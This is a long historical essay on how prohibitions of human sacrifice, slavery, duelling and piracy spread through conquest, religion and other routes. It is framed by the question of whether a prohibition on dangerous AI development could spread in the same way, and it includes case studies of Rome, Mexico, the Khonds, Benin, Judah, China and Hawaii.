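# How moral prohibitions spread across societies and whether norms against dangerous AI could follow

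## What a moral prohibition is and how one can travel

A moral prohibition is a shared rule that an act is wrong in itself, which people enforce by shame as well as by law. Human sacrifice, slavery and duelling all had respectable defenders for centuries, and almost every society now condemns them. Historians and political scientists disagree about how the condemnation spread from one society to another. Some credit conquering empires, while others credit religion, imitation of high-status people, moral campaigns or economic interest. Some scientists, campaigners and politicians now want governments to treat certain kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) development as something no country may do, and how the older prohibitions spread is part of the evidence on whether this one could.

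A moral prohibition is one kind of norm, a standard of behaviour that members of a group expect of one another. In *The Mechanics of Moral Change* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher counts a rule as moral only if a society shares it and uses it to criticise and punish conduct. This excludes conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on. British drivers keep to the left because other British drivers do, and they change sides in France without feeling that they have done wrong.

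A law is a rule that a state writes down and enforces, and it can exist for centuries without a moral prohibition behind it. European rulers legislated against duelling from the Middle Ages, yet gentlemen went on fighting because their peers despised a man who refused. A moral prohibition can also exist without a law, as with adultery, which is legal but still considered shameful in many countries.

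A change in factual belief is harder to separate from a moral change. A people that kills captives to bring rain may stop because it no longer thinks the killing brings rain, and it may still have no objection to sacrifice as such. In *Socially-Sanctioned Group Violence*, a chapter of her book *Toward a Theory of Peace*, Randall Forsberg describes another possibility, in which people go on believing that a practice works but stop caring about what it achieves. They hold a moral prohibition only if they would refuse the killing even when it worked and they wanted the result. Historians can seldom observe directly whether people would refuse under those conditions.

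Forsberg also points out that societies which approved of such violence generally thought the same act wrong outside its approved setting. Societies that considered it a duty to kill captives at an altar, for example, still treated killing a neighbour as murder. So a new prohibition often removes an exemption from a rule people already hold, which is a smaller change for them than accepting a wholly new rule.

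Internalisation is the stage at which people follow a norm without weighing the pros and cons. Danaher illustrates it with the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of conscience, in which people first thought "I ought to do this, because the group will punish me if I don't" and over time came to think "I ought to do this, because it is right". A taboo is an even stronger prohibition, one that people hardly consider breaking, whatever they might gain. Some scholars describe the non-use of nuclear weapons as a taboo.

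### The three practices

Forsberg lists five forms of approved violence that people practised on every continent for centuries or millennia: human sacrifice, slavery, ritual cannibalism, physical punishment and war. Duelling was less widespread, occurring in Europe and the societies that Europeans settled. She adds that some societies never had a given practice, or knew of it elsewhere and found it unthinkable, though they were similar in size and complexity to societies that had it. The dates of condemnation below therefore mark early documented cases, and people may well have objected long before.

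| Practice | Where accepted | Early condemnation | When it largely ended | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human sacrifice | Every continent, mainly in farming societies | Biblical laws against child sacrifice; a Roman Senate ban in 97 BC | The Mediterranean by late antiquity; northern Europe by about 1100; central Mexico after 1521; parts of West Africa and India in the 19th century | Isolated killings, which police treat as murder |
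| Slavery | Every continent | Gregory of Nyssa, a Christian bishop, in the 4th century; Spain's ban on enslaving indigenous people in 1542; organised campaigns from the 1780s | In law: most British colonies in the 1830s, the United States in 1865, Brazil in 1888, Mauritania in 1981 | Illegal bondage and forced labour in many countries |
| Duelling | Europe from the Renaissance and its settler societies, among nobles, officers and gentlemen | Medieval legislation; the Catholic Council of Trent in 1563 | England by the 1850s; most of the United States after the Civil War; continental Europe after the First World War | Ritual fencing in some German-speaking student fraternities |

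The table obscures a lot of variation. Mauritania abolished slavery 148 years after the British Parliament passed its abolition act, and for much of that time it was a holdout, an actor that continues a practice after others have given it up. Legal abolition is also a poor guide to how many people remained in bondage the following year.

### Four routes and five explanations

A prohibition can reach a new society by coercion, when outsiders punish the practice until people stop. It can also spread by persuasion, when people come to believe that the act is wrong, or by imitation, when they copy others whom they admire or want to join. Finally, people may stop out of self-interest, because circumstances have changed and the practice no longer benefits them. These routes should leave different evidence. People who stopped only because they were coerced should resume the practice when the punishment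 ends, as should people who stopped out of self-interest when the practice benefits them again.

Historians' explanations combine these routes in different proportions:

- The case for conquest is that empires suppressed practices among the peoples they subdued, and that later generations grew up knowing nothing else.
- The case for religion is that new doctrines changed what converts thought they owed to other people, and that missionaries and clergy carried those doctrines across borders.
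- The case for elite emulation is that people copy those of higher standing. It bears most on practices that rest on an honour code, the rules that decide who deserves respect within a group of peers.
- The case for moral entrepreneurs is that people who campaign to make others see a practice as wrong can win over critical states, those without whose support a norm cannot achieve its purpose, and so start a norm cascade, in which the rest adopt the norm rapidly because others have.
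- The case for material interest is that societies gave up these practices when they stopped being profitable or useful, and found the moral reasons afterwards.

The same prohibition may also arise in different societies without spreading between them. The philosopher Hanno Sauer argues in *Moral Teleology* (2023) that new knowledge, technology, larger groups, social movements and experiments in living push societies towards moral improvement, and that institutions preserve the gains. If he is right, two societies could abandon the same practice separately because similar forces acted on both.

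### Nadelmann's stages and the example of piracy

In *Global prohibition regimes*, the political scientist Ethan Nadelmann (1990) compared the norms against piracy, slavery, counterfeiting, drug trafficking, aircraft hijacking and the killing of endangered animals. A global prohibition regime is a norm written into international law and the criminal law of most states, with means of enforcement. Nadelmann argues that most such regimes pass through four or five stages, which the reading notes *Nadelman* (2008) quote at length.

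In the first stage, most societies regard the activity as legitimate under certain conditions, and states are often its main sponsors. Sea raiding fits this description well. Colás (2016), in *Barbary Coast in the expansion of international society*, distinguishes piracy, which is illegal robbery at sea, from privateering, in which a ruler licensed private captains to rob enemy ships in wartime. Corsairing was the Mediterranean form of privateering, driven partly by hostility between Christians and Muslims. In practice, rulers blurred the distinction between piracy and privateering. Thomson, in *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns*, records that pirates brought revenue to the English crown and cheap goods to European markets, and that the most successful received knighthoods or naval posts.

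In the second stage of Nadelmann's scheme, legal scholars, religious groups and other moral entrepreneurs redefine the activity as an evil, and governments find it harder to take part openly. Piracy fits this stage less well because, on Thomson's account, the decisive complaint came from a foreign ruler with leverage over a trading company rather than from moralists. English pirates were plundering the ships of the Mogul emperor of India, who suspected the English East India Company of working with them and held it responsible for his ships' safety. The company turned to the British state for naval protection. Patrols only drove the pirates from Eastern waters to the Bahamas, so Britain had to close the colonial markets for stolen goods and replace corrupt officials. By the early eighteenth century it was hanging pirates in groups.

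In the third stage, supporters press all states to criminalise the activity and to sign conventions. European governments were slow to do this against the corsairs of North Africa's Barbary Coast, because each could buy protection and leave its rivals exposed. The United States also bought protection, for $642,500 plus $21,600 a year in naval supplies. In 1816 Britain informed the ruler of Algiers that the Congress of Vienna had abolished piracy and slavery, and an Anglo-Dutch fleet then destroyed his navy, but the raids soon resumed. A plan for a joint force failed in 1818 because Britain did not want Russian warships in the Mediterranean. France ended the raids by invading Algiers in 1830. States gave up privateering by agreement. Seven renounced it in the Declaration of Paris in 1856, and Colás reports that within two years all but four of the forty-six states invited to join had done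 so, though the United States never did.

In the fourth stage, much of the world makes the activity a crime and polices it, with conventions to coordinate these efforts. SafeSeas (2020) explains that under the present law of the sea, piracy happens only on the high seas. An attack in a state's own waters counts as robbery at sea and falls under national law and a separate 1988 convention. Some regimes then reach a fifth stage, in which the activity persists only on a small scale in obscure places. Piracy has come close, but according to the Peace Palace Library's *Pirates, Buccaneers and Privateers*, most attacks reported today take place in waters that coastal states control, where the old definition does not apply.

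The stages do not explain why a practice moves from one to the next. Nadelmann names two motives for building such a regime. States cannot deal with cross-border crime alone, and people hold moral and religious convictions that bring them no political or economic advantage. Piracy supports the first motive much better. Thomson concludes that European statesmen, not society at large, delegitimized state-licensed private violence as one practice after another caused trouble between governments. Power also matters. In *Policing the Globe*, Andreas and Nadelmann attribute the spread of international policing mainly to Western states exporting their own rules.

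Not every scholar thinks norms advance through fixed stages. According to the UCI School of Social Sciences' *New book by Sandholtz takes historical look at modern day pirates* (2009), Wayne Sandholtz and Kendall Stiles find repeated cycles: a controversial event starts an argument over how the rules apply, the outcome changes the rules, and the changed rules frame the next argument. Their model explains reversals better than Nadelmann's, but his is more specific about when prohibitions succeed. He argues that success depends on how vulnerable the activity is to enforcement, as well as on commitment and resources. Piracy is vulnerable because pirates need ships and a port where someone will buy the cargo. Drug producers are harder to find because they can work in a shed, and their trade has survived laws against it in nearly every country.

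### Why the mechanisms are hard to tell apart

Suppose a historian lists forty societies that gave up slavery and finds that most were industrialising. This is weaker evidence that material interest drove abolition than it appears, because the forty societies may not be independent cases. Jamaica, Barbados, Mauritius and the Cape Colony, for example, all ended slavery because of a single act of the British Parliament. The statistician Francis Galton raised this objection in 1889 to the anthropologist Edward Tylor's comparisons of customs across societies, and it is still called Galton's problem. Neighbouring or related societies tend to duplicate one another, as *Galton's Problem as network autocorrelation* puts it, because peoples split, migrate and borrow. Bromham (2018), in *Parasites and politics*, warns that analysts who ignore this can mistake an indirect or accidental link for a cause.

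Statisticians can include ties between societies in their models, but few published cross-cultural studies try to, according to an earlier review cited in *Non-Independence of Nations*. The article itself cautions against applying any single remedy to every case. Correcting for borrowing between societies poses a further problem for the history of prohibitions, because it would remove what that history needs to explain. It is more useful to establish dates and contacts, including who knew of the new rule, who had power over whom, and whether the change came before or after the missionaries, the gunboats or the fall in profits.

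Even good dates may not show which mechanism spread a prohibition, because several often act at once. In the Mediterranean, Colás finds that treaties, naval threats, colonial rule and the growth of free trade all worked against the corsairs within a few decades. There is less evidence of what people felt. *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, by Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, presents a program that estimates from old texts how strongly people linked a word with moral ideas. Its estimates correlate at about 0.67 with modern word-association data. But the American texts it uses begin in the 1850s, after Britain had freed its slaves and when dueling had nearly disappeared in England.

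Studying only successful campaigns also leads people to overrate whatever those campaigners happened to do. People remember the abolitionists because they won. The American temperance movement against alcohol had a mass middle-class following by the mid-1830s and close ties to anti-slavery, according to CEDRO, a drug research centre in Amsterdam. It eventually won a national ban, which lasted from 1920 to 1933. Similar people campaigned for both causes with similar moral confidence, but the prohibition of slavery spread across the world, while the United States repealed its ban on alcohol. According to Crawford, an American campaign to protect all private property at sea revived arguments against privateering that went back to Benjamin Franklin, but it failed at the Hague Peace Conference of 1907.

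### What "dangerous AI development" means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. Dangerous AI development means work towards superintelligence or recursive self-improvement by people who have no reliable way to keep the results under human control. People can dispute where ordinary frontier work becomes dangerous, because a company might reach superintelligence by improving its existing models one version at a time.

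Regulating such work means allowing it on conditions, such as a licence, safety tests, inspections or a duty to report accidents. Prohibiting it means refusing it whatever precautions the builder offers. A pause falls between the two, since it forbids the work for a set time or until someone meets a stated condition. Privateering went from regulation to prohibition. A captain's commission was a licence, and Spain revised its 1621 privateering ordinance eight times to keep captains in check, but the Declaration of Paris abolished the licence. American alcohol policy went the other way in 1933, from a ban to licensed sale. A moral prohibition also disgraces careful operators, whereas regulation disgraces only careless ones. A person can therefore want strict supervision of frontier AI but oppose a ban on building any kind of it, and a government that banned superintelligence would still have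 to decide how to regulate the rest.

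## The case for conquest: empires against human sacrifice

On the conquest view, a prohibition spreads when a power that holds it comes to rule people who do not. Missionaries must convince people, and admired neighbours must wait to be copied, but a government can stop a public ceremony wherever it has soldiers. The conquered people don't have to agree that the ceremony is wrong. If they fear the punishment enough to stop, their grandchildren will grow up without seeing it. The best evidence for this view is human sacrifice. In Gaul, central Mexico, the hills of eastern India and the West African kingdom of Benin, people killed for their gods or kings for generations, and they stopped doing so in public under foreign rule.

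Forsberg's *Socially-Sanctioned Group Violence* goes further. When imperial administrators confronted people with an utterly alien view of the world, she writes, the beliefs behind those people's rituals "simply caved in". She compares such beliefs to a thick-skinned balloon that survives years of knocks but collapses as soon as something sharp pricks it. People are already inclined against violence, she argues, so a society has to work constantly to justify a killing. She quotes a Khond ritual text from India in which the priest asks the earth goddess, "why have you instituted this miserable heart-rending rite?" The claim is that conquest was the usual way for the prohibition to pass from one people to another, though some societies gave up human sacrifice without being conquered.

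### Rome and Spain

The Romans banned human sacrifice among themselves before they suppressed it abroad. After their defeat at Cannae in 216 BC, they buried two Gauls and two Greeks alive in the cattle market at Rome, and they did so again in about 113 BC. The Senate banned human sacrifice in 97 BC.

The emperors then acted in stages against the druids, the priests of Gaul and Britain. Augustus forbade Roman citizens to take part in druidic rites. Tiberius moved against the druids themselves, and Claudius, who ruled from AD 41 to 54, banned their religion altogether. In about AD 60 Roman troops crossed to the island of Anglesey and cut down the groves where, according to the historian Tacitus, the druids covered their altars with the blood of captives. The Gauls may have given up only the part of the ceremony that Rome punished. The geographer Pomponius Mela, who wrote in Claudius's time,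 reported that they no longer killed their victims but still led them to the altar and drew a little blood.

Spain acted faster. Hernán Cortés had his men throw down the images of the gods at Cempoala in 1519 and captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in August 1521. From 1525 friars and their converts pulled down temples. In 1539 an inquisition led by the bishop of Mexico condemned Don Carlos, a nobleman of Texcoco, for urging people to keep their ancestors' religion, and the authorities burned him. Aztec sacrifice needed temples, priests and a steady supply of war captives, and the conquest removed all three within a few years.

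However, Mexico is weaker evidence that people changed their minds than that they changed their behaviour. Epidemics killed most of the population of central Mexico within a century of the conquest. Forsberg herself notes that some customs died out along with the people who practised them.

### The campaign against the Khonds

The Khonds (also spelled Kond or Kandha) farm the hills of Odisha in eastern India. In 1836 the East India Company, which then governed much of India for Britain, sent troops into the small state of Goomsur to collect unpaid tribute. Officers who pursued its ruler into the hills heard that the Khonds practiced human sacrifice.

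The Khonds' neighbours called a sacrificial victim a *meriah*. Middlemen bought or kidnapped victims from the surrounding districts, according to a contemporary account on The Victorian Web. Villagers treated the victims kindly, gave them land and let them marry, but their children became victims too. The Spectator's *Krondistan*, an 1863 review of the officer John Campbell's memoirs, reports that some tribes sacrificed to secure a harvest and others to win the favour of a war god. In Goomsur the villagers got the victim drunk, suffocated him or her in mud before the village idol, and buried pieces of the flesh along their boundaries.

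The best-known account of the beliefs behind the rite comes from another officer, Samuel Charters Macpherson, in *Memorials of Service in India*. He describes a god of light who created the world and a jealous earth goddess who brought evil into it. One Khond sect held that the god had defeated her in the struggle that followed. The other believed that she remained unconquered and allowed people to prosper only if they worshipped her with human sacrifice. In this sect's view, each sacrifice benefited all mankind as well as the village that paid for it. A Khond of the second sect who gave up the rite would therefore have thought he was putting everyone at risk.

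Officials disagreed at first about whether force could work. In May 1837 a senior official named Russell advised the government of Madras that no system of coercion could succeed across such a large and mostly independent territory. He recommended building up contact with the nearest tribes and using "our moral influence rather than our power". The government accepted his advice.

Campbell, who had been Russell's assistant, combined persuasion with threats. He called the hill chiefs of Goomsur to a meeting and told them the government would take a life for every life they sacrificed. He then told them that the British had once sacrificed people too, when they were ignorant and poor, and had prospered since they stopped.

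The chiefs answered that their fathers had handed down the custom and that they had thought it right. But they said they were now subjects of the "Great Government" and had to obey it, so it would not be their fault if the crops failed or disease came. They asked permission to sacrifice animals instead, as people on the plains did. The reviewer in The Spectator concluded that the chiefs had believed none of Campbell's speech and gave up their victims because they accepted a government's right to command.

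The campaign became more violent as it spread. In 1845 the government set up a special agency to suppress the rite, and in 1846 and 1847 the Khonds rose in a general revolt. The historian Crispin Bates notes in *Human Sacrifice in Colonial Central India* (2006) that people at the time blamed the ban and the famines that followed it, but he thinks loss of land and the land tax probably mattered at least as much. Many people died when the army put the revolt down. Campbell's reviewer credited him with using force only once. People in one large Khond village still tell of British soldiers hanging men from a mango tree.

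Between 1837 and 1854 the officers reported rescuing 1,506 people, of whom 789 were female. The largest group, 666, came from the district of Chinna Kimedi. The officers collected these people over seventeen years, so the total does not support The Spectator's inference that more than fifteen hundred people were waiting to be slaughtered in 1837. Some of those rescued may have been children born after the campaign began, and others may have been captives or bonded labourers whom chiefs kept in their houses as a sign of rank. The total also can't be used to estimate how many people the Khonds killed each year.

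Officials accepted a buffalo in place of the human victim, which let the Khonds obey the government without abandoning the goddess. They later exempted Khond land from tax in return for the change. The government closed the agency in 1861. The Spectator was less sure of Campbell's success in its 1878 notice of his death than it had been in 1863. It wrote that he had either stamped out human sacrifice or driven those who kept it up into the remotest hills.

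### Leeson's economic explanation

In *Human Sacrifice* (2014), the economist Peter Leeson argues that the rite protected property. A village with a good harvest was worth raiding, and it could make itself a less attractive target by publicly destroying some of its wealth. Killing an expensive victim was a visible loss that was hard to fake. On his account, villagers paid their share because of their religious beliefs.

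Victims were expensive. *Economics of Human Sacrifice* (Conversable Economist, 2014) quotes Leeson's evidence that the Khonds priced them in "lives". One life was one item of property, such as a buffalo, a pig, a fowl, a bag of grain or a set of brass pots, and a victim cost between ten and sixty lives. In the usual mix of goods, sixty lives came to six bullocks, six buffaloes, six sacks of grain, six sets of pots, twelve sheep, six pigs and eighteen fowls.

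If Leeson is right, the British did not need to change anyone's morals. A government that stopped villages from raiding one another would have removed the reason for sacrifice, and the Khonds would have given it up out of self-interest. His theory has more trouble explaining why they went on sacrificing buffalo for another century. A buffalo counted as one life, so the substitute destroyed far less wealth than a human victim had. And if British protection had made destroying wealth pointless, the Khonds had no obvious reason to sacrifice buffalo at all. The simpler explanation is that many of them still thought the goddess required an offering, though they may also have enjoyed the feast and the prestige. Simpul Behera, who repeatedly observed the present-day festival, also concludes in *The Meriah and Kedu Rituals of the Kandha Tribe* that these rituals are basically about farming and the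 fertility of the soil.

### Benin in 1897

Bates cites the historian Robin Law, who argued that human sacrifice was integral to state ritual in Benin, in what is now southern Nigeria, and in two other West African kingdoms, Dahomey and Asante. Kings had people, often prisoners of war, killed at the funerals and investitures of dignitaries. Law found that the killings seem to have increased during and just after the abolition of slavery.

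In January 1897 Benin's soldiers killed most of a British party led by James Phillips, an acting consul-general. Phillips had insisted on visiting the city during royal rites that were closed to foreigners. Two months earlier he had asked London for permission to depose the king, Oba Ovonramwen, suggesting that the ivory in the palace would cover the cost. In February a British force of about 1,200 men took the city. They found many bodies, some probably of people the court had sacrificed in the hope of stopping the British advance. They sent the king into exile and carried off thousands of brass and ivory works.

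Public sacrifice in Benin ended within weeks, whereas the campaign against Khond sacrifice lasted a quarter of a century, probably because of who controlled the rite. The British could end a royal ceremony by removing the king, but each group of Khond villages held its own sacrifices, so officers had to win over or intimidate one set of chiefs after another. Mexico was closer to Benin, since the Aztec state had organised its largest ceremonies from the capital.

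### How far to trust the conquerors

Most of this history comes from people who had something to gain by telling it. Caesar described the druids' burnt victims while he was conquering Gaul. In 1550 the Spanish scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda used Aztec sacrifice to argue that Spain's wars in the Americas were just. Reginald Bacon, an officer on the Benin expedition, titled his account of it *Benin: The City of Blood*.

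Bates shows the effect of such motives in Bastar, a kingdom next to the Khond hills. John MacVicar, Campbell's assistant there, declared before crossing the border that he had proof of human sacrifice. The agency's officers owed their posts to the practice, and their expeditions usually led to better tax collection or higher tribute. Indian rulers also learned to use the accusation. In 1853 one raja had a subordinate chief deposed on a charge of practising human sacrifice, and Campbell later admitted that the charges on both sides were "mere recrimination".

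The worst case came to court in 1886, after a man named Jadik disappeared. The chief priest of Bastar's main temple gave a British official a graphic description of a human sacrifice ten years earlier, and several men confessed to kidnapping victims. At the trial in Raipur they withdrew their statements. One testified that police from the neighbouring state of Jeypore, which had a long-running territorial dispute with Bastar, had tied him up for four days and shown him a gallows. The priest said his victims had been goats and occasionally buffaloes, and he had called them human because everyone insisted on it. The prosecution collapsed, and the British never convicted anyone in Bastar of human sacrifice. They nevertheless replaced the kingdom's chief minister with one of their own officials in 1886 and raised its tribute to 15,000 rupees.

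The anthropologist Felix Padel has extended such doubts to the Khonds themselves. Georg Pfeffer (2016), in *'Old' British versus 'Old' German Anthropology*, answers that Padel did no fieldwork among the Khonds and that they would have told him about their former custom. Pfeffer, who visited the region over more than twenty years, reports that in every village of one Khond group a ritual specialist looks after rusty chains and other metal instruments once used on human victims. Khonds could have absorbed the colonial version of their past, but it is harder to see why village after village would guard the equipment for a rite that officials had invented. Khonds very probably did sacrifice people. How often is much less certain, since David Gibbins, in *Human sacrifice in the Rumpa Rebellion in India 1879-80*, knows of only one surviving account by a European eyewitness.

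In Mexico, archaeologists can check the colonial chronicles against physical remains. Since 2015 they have uncovered more than 600 skulls from a rack beside the main temple of Tenochtitlan. The skulls confirm that the Aztecs killed people on a large scale, but they don't confirm the figure of 80,400 victims that some chronicles give for a single festival in 1487. In Yucatán, by contrast, the friar Diego de Landa used torture to obtain many confessions of human sacrifice in 1562, and historians still disagree about how many were true.

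### What the conquerors actually forbade

For about five centuries after the Senate banned human sacrifice in 97 BC, Romans watched gladiators fight to the death and wild animals kill condemned prisoners. Many of those who died in the arena were criminals, and Caesar wrote that the druids also preferred to sacrifice thieves and other offenders, burning innocent people only when there were too few offenders. Others who died in the arena were captives, like those whose blood Tacitus described on the altars of Anglesey. The ban covered only one reason for killing, and Romans would have said that the druids killed to please the gods, while the arena punished the guilty and entertained the public.

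Later conquerors had similar exemptions. Spain burned heretics, and Campbell threatened to execute Khonds for sacrificing meriahs. So the rule these empires spread was narrower than a general respect for human life, which may have made it easier to impose. Padel considers the remaining exemptions more important than the ban. According to Down To Earth's *Roles have reversed*, a review of his book, he argues that the state and the mining companies now sacrifice the Khonds, who have themselves stopped sacrificing people.

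### Whether the prohibition outlasted the conquerors

Public human sacrifice did not return after Mexico became independent in 1821, India in 1947 or Nigeria in 1960. In Benin, the British restored the monarchy in 1914, and the court's annual festival continues with animals sacrificed instead of people. People may have come to see human sacrifice as wrong, but fear of punishment could also explain why it did not return, because all three countries kept their laws against murder.

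Periods of weak colonial control are a better test, and they suggest that the first generation had not changed its mind. Campbell thought much of his work came undone during his years away from the hills. Gibbins concludes from a revolt further south in 1879 and 1880 that the British had not fully suppressed meriah sacrifice, and anthropologists were still hearing rumours of it well into the twentieth century. Pfeffer writes that he has indisputable evidence of a human sacrifice around the turn of the millennium, under extraordinary conditions, but he withholds the details, so nobody else can check it.

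The most revealing evidence is a prayer that the anthropologist Hermann Niggemeyer recorded at the Khonds' buffalo sacrifice in 1955 and 1956, eight years after the British had left India. Pfeffer reports that the sacrificer referred to the ban on human victims and named the officers behind it, calling Macpherson "Mukmol Sahib" and Campbell "Kemel Sahib". The chiefs of Goomsur had made the same excuse in 1837, when they said they would not be to blame if the crops failed. People who had internalised the prohibition would not have needed to mention a foreign order. But people often keep reciting ritual words they no longer believe, and some of the Khonds Niggemeyer recorded may have found the idea of killing a person as repellent as he did.

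The Khonds' beliefs did not collapse as Forsberg's account would predict. They kept the goddess and the festival, and some of them still bury parts of the buffalo in their fields to make the crops grow. Sam Wilby writes in *Buffalo politics* (2026) that buffalo sacrifices happen on a much smaller scale than before but remain important political events in parts of southern Odisha. Behera reports that many Khonds are now giving up animal sacrifice too, which the British never required. The anthropologist F. G. Bailey thought he saw the same decline in the 1950s and attributed it to the expense and to Hindu disapproval.

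## The case for religion: doctrine, conversion and delay

If Bailey was right about Hindu disapproval of animal sacrifice, the Khonds were adopting a religious standard that no government forced on them. Those who credit religion with spreading moral prohibitions think this has happened many times. Merchants and monks can carry a doctrine across borders, and a king who accepts it is bound by the same law as his subjects. Religious teachers can also tell people that the gods do not want victims. The British could threaten to execute Khonds for human sacrifice, but they had no religious authority to say what the earth goddess wanted.

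The case for religion dates back to at least about 313, when the bishop Eusebius of Caesarea wrote that pagans gave up human sacrifice only after the gospel had reached them (quoted in the essay *The Narrowing Circle*). His dates are wrong, since the Roman Senate banned the practice before Christianity existed. Better evidence for religion's role comes from ancient Judah, China and Hawaii, where people stopped without a foreign conqueror forbidding the rite.

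### Judah: a god who refuses the offering

Some Israelites burned children at the Tophet, a ritual site in the Valley of Hinnom at Jerusalem. Most scholars accept that the rite was child sacrifice and connect it with similar rites in Phoenicia and Carthage. Biblical writers repeatedly condemn the practice. Leviticus prescribes stoning for anyone who gives a child to Molech, traditionally understood as a foreign god. In the book of Jeremiah, God says he never commanded such offerings and they never entered his mind.

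Jeremiah probably denied this because some worshippers believed that God had commanded it, and they could point to a verse in Exodus that tells the Israelites to give God their firstborn sons. A later chapter adds that they must redeem those sons, and the Book of Numbers sets the price at five shekels of silver. In Genesis, God orders Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, stops him at the last moment and provides a ram. In these passages the firstborn still belonged to God, but parents could give an animal or money in the child's place. Some Jewish families still hold a redemption ceremony, in which the father gives five silver coins to a man of priestly descent.

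The Khonds made a similar exchange when they began sacrificing buffalo instead of people, but they kept telling the goddess that British officers were to blame for the change. An Israelite father who paid five shekels to redeem his firstborn son had no reason to apologize to God, because he believed God had commanded the payment.

Violence and conquest, as well as doctrine, helped end child sacrifice in Judah. According to the Second Book of Kings, two kings of Judah burned their own sons, and King Josiah, who reigned in the late seventh century BC, wrecked the Tophet, where children were sacrificed, during a violent purge of rival cults. References in Jeremiah and Ezekiel suggest that the rite may have survived him. The Babylonians then destroyed Jerusalem in 586 BC and deported much of its elite. They had no policy against child sacrifice, but they broke up the society that had practised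 it. Later Jewish writers treat it as a sin of their ancestors and of foreigners.

### China: a slow decline and a relapse

The kings of the Shang dynasty, who ruled part of northern China until about 1046 BC, offered captives to their ancestors. They also had attendants buried with dead rulers to serve them, a custom historians call retainer sacrifice. Inscriptions on the bones that Shang diviners used record more than 13,000 victims. The killings became much rarer after the Zhou, a neighbouring people, overthrew the Shang. But the Zhou did not abolish retainer sacrifice, and some nobles under them continued it for centuries. In 621 BC, 177 people were buried with Duke Mu of the state of Qin. Qin banned the custom in 384 BC.

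Between those dates Chinese writers began to record objections. When the Duke of Song had a lesser ruler sacrificed in 641 BC, one of his ministers protested that sacrifice exists for the benefit of people and asked which spirit would accept a human victim. The philosopher Mencius reports that Confucius cursed whoever first made human figures for burial, apparently because they looked too much like real people. Other critics relied on embarrassment. In a story from the *Book of Rites*, a widow and her steward plan to bury people with her late husband. The husband's brother says that nobody could look after the dead man better than the two of them, and they drop the plan.

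In the third century BC the administrator Li Bing ended the sacrifice of girls to a river god in Sichuan, which Qin had conquered. Scientific American's *How Human Sacrifice Propped Up the Social Order* mentions a suggestion that he was exposing a fraud by local families, who had been getting rid of unwanted daughters and collecting compensation. If so, he did not need to change anyone's theology to end the practice.

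China also shows that a dominant doctrine can fail to stop a practice. When the founder of the Ming dynasty died in 1398, the court had dozens of his concubines killed to accompany him, even though its officials had spent their youth memorising Confucian texts. The Ming emperors kept up the custom until 1464, when the dying Emperor Yingzong forbade it, more than 1,800 years after Qin's ban.

### Hawaii: rulers who dropped their own religion

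Hawaiians lived under *kapu*, sacred rules that, among other things, forbade men and women to eat together. Chiefs had people killed at the main temples, including some who had broken the rules. Joseph Watts, who studies the evolution of religion, writes in PsyPost's *Ritual slaughter* (2016) that a Hawaiian who broke a taboo could offer a slave's life in place of his own.

In November 1819, six months after the death of King Kamehameha I, his son Liholiho ate with the women at a feast. The dead king's widow Kaʻahumanu, who shared power with Liholiho, had pressed him to do it, and the high priest supported them. Liholiho then ordered the destruction of the temples and their images, which ended the temple sacrifices. A cousin fought to defend the old religion and died in battle in December. When the first American missionaries landed the following spring, they had expected to begin by ending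 the old temple worship, but Liholiho had already done so.

The Hawaiians had already met other Christians. Foreign sailors had been breaking kapu in front of them for forty years without any visible punishment from the gods, and they had heard that the king of Tahiti had converted to Christianity. Kaʻahumanu also stood to gain from ending kapu, since it barred even the highest-ranking women from the temples where chiefs dealt with the gods. Hawaii is good evidence that when rulers and priests control a religion, a handful of them can end a practice in weeks. But Liholiho had no new doctrine to offer, so the case is poor evidence for the power of one.

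### Sacrifice as a support for rulers

Rulers elsewhere in the Pacific had good reason to keep the rite, according to Watts, Sheehan and colleagues (2016). *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies* compares 93 Austronesian cultures, whose seafaring ancestors left Taiwan about five thousand years ago and spread as far as Madagascar and Easter Island. The records describe each culture, as far as possible, before colonial rule and conversion to a world religion. Forty of the 93 practised human sacrifice. *The Dark Side of Religion*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, gives the number that did so at each level of social stratification, meaning inherited differences in wealth and status.

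| Stratification | Cultures | With human sacrifice | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian: no inherited differences | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Moderate: inherited differences | 46 | 17 | 37% |
| High: inherited differences and little chance of moving up | 27 | 18 | 67% |

These figures cannot show whether sacrifice strengthened hierarchy or hierarchy encouraged sacrifice. They also raise Galton's problem, since many of the cultures share ancestors. Gray and Watts (2017) explain in *Cultural macroevolution matters* how the team dealt with both problems. The team used family trees of the Austronesian languages as a guide to the cultures' ancestry. A program then estimated, across 4,200 likely versions of the tree, how often cultures had gained or lost each trait. The team compared a model in which sacrifice and stratification changed independently with one in which having either trait could affect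 the chance of gaining or losing the other.

The second model fitted the data better. Cultures that sacrificed people were less likely to lose their social ranks and more likely to develop rigid classes. The victims were typically slaves or other people of low status, and the organisers were usually chiefs and priests, some of whom claimed descent from gods. Watts and colleagues infer that elites used the sacrifices to frighten everyone else into obedience.

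The anthropologist Michael Winkelman questioned this finding, telling Scientific American that he suspected the team was measuring socially approved killing in general. Other critics object that a family tree misrepresents cultures, because they borrow from their neighbours in a way that species mostly do not. Gray and Watts answer that in simulations the trees were roughly accurate even with realistic amounts of borrowing between languages. That is a reasonable defence of the trees, but it doesn't prove that sacrifice itself passed from parent culture to daughter culture. A quarter of the egalitarian cultures also sacrificed people, and they can't have done so to keep down an underclass.

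If the finding is right, it complicates the case for religion, because religion helped keep the practice going. A preacher who told a chief that the gods wanted no more victims was asking him to give up a tool he used to rule. Because the records stop before conversion, the study cannot show how often chiefs agreed.

### The dispute over moralising gods

Some psychologists and anthropologists credit religion with a much larger effect. On their theory, belief in moralising gods, who punish people for wronging one another, allowed strangers to trust each other and so made large societies possible. Others think this belief arose after large societies did, in which case new doctrines may have followed social changes already under way.

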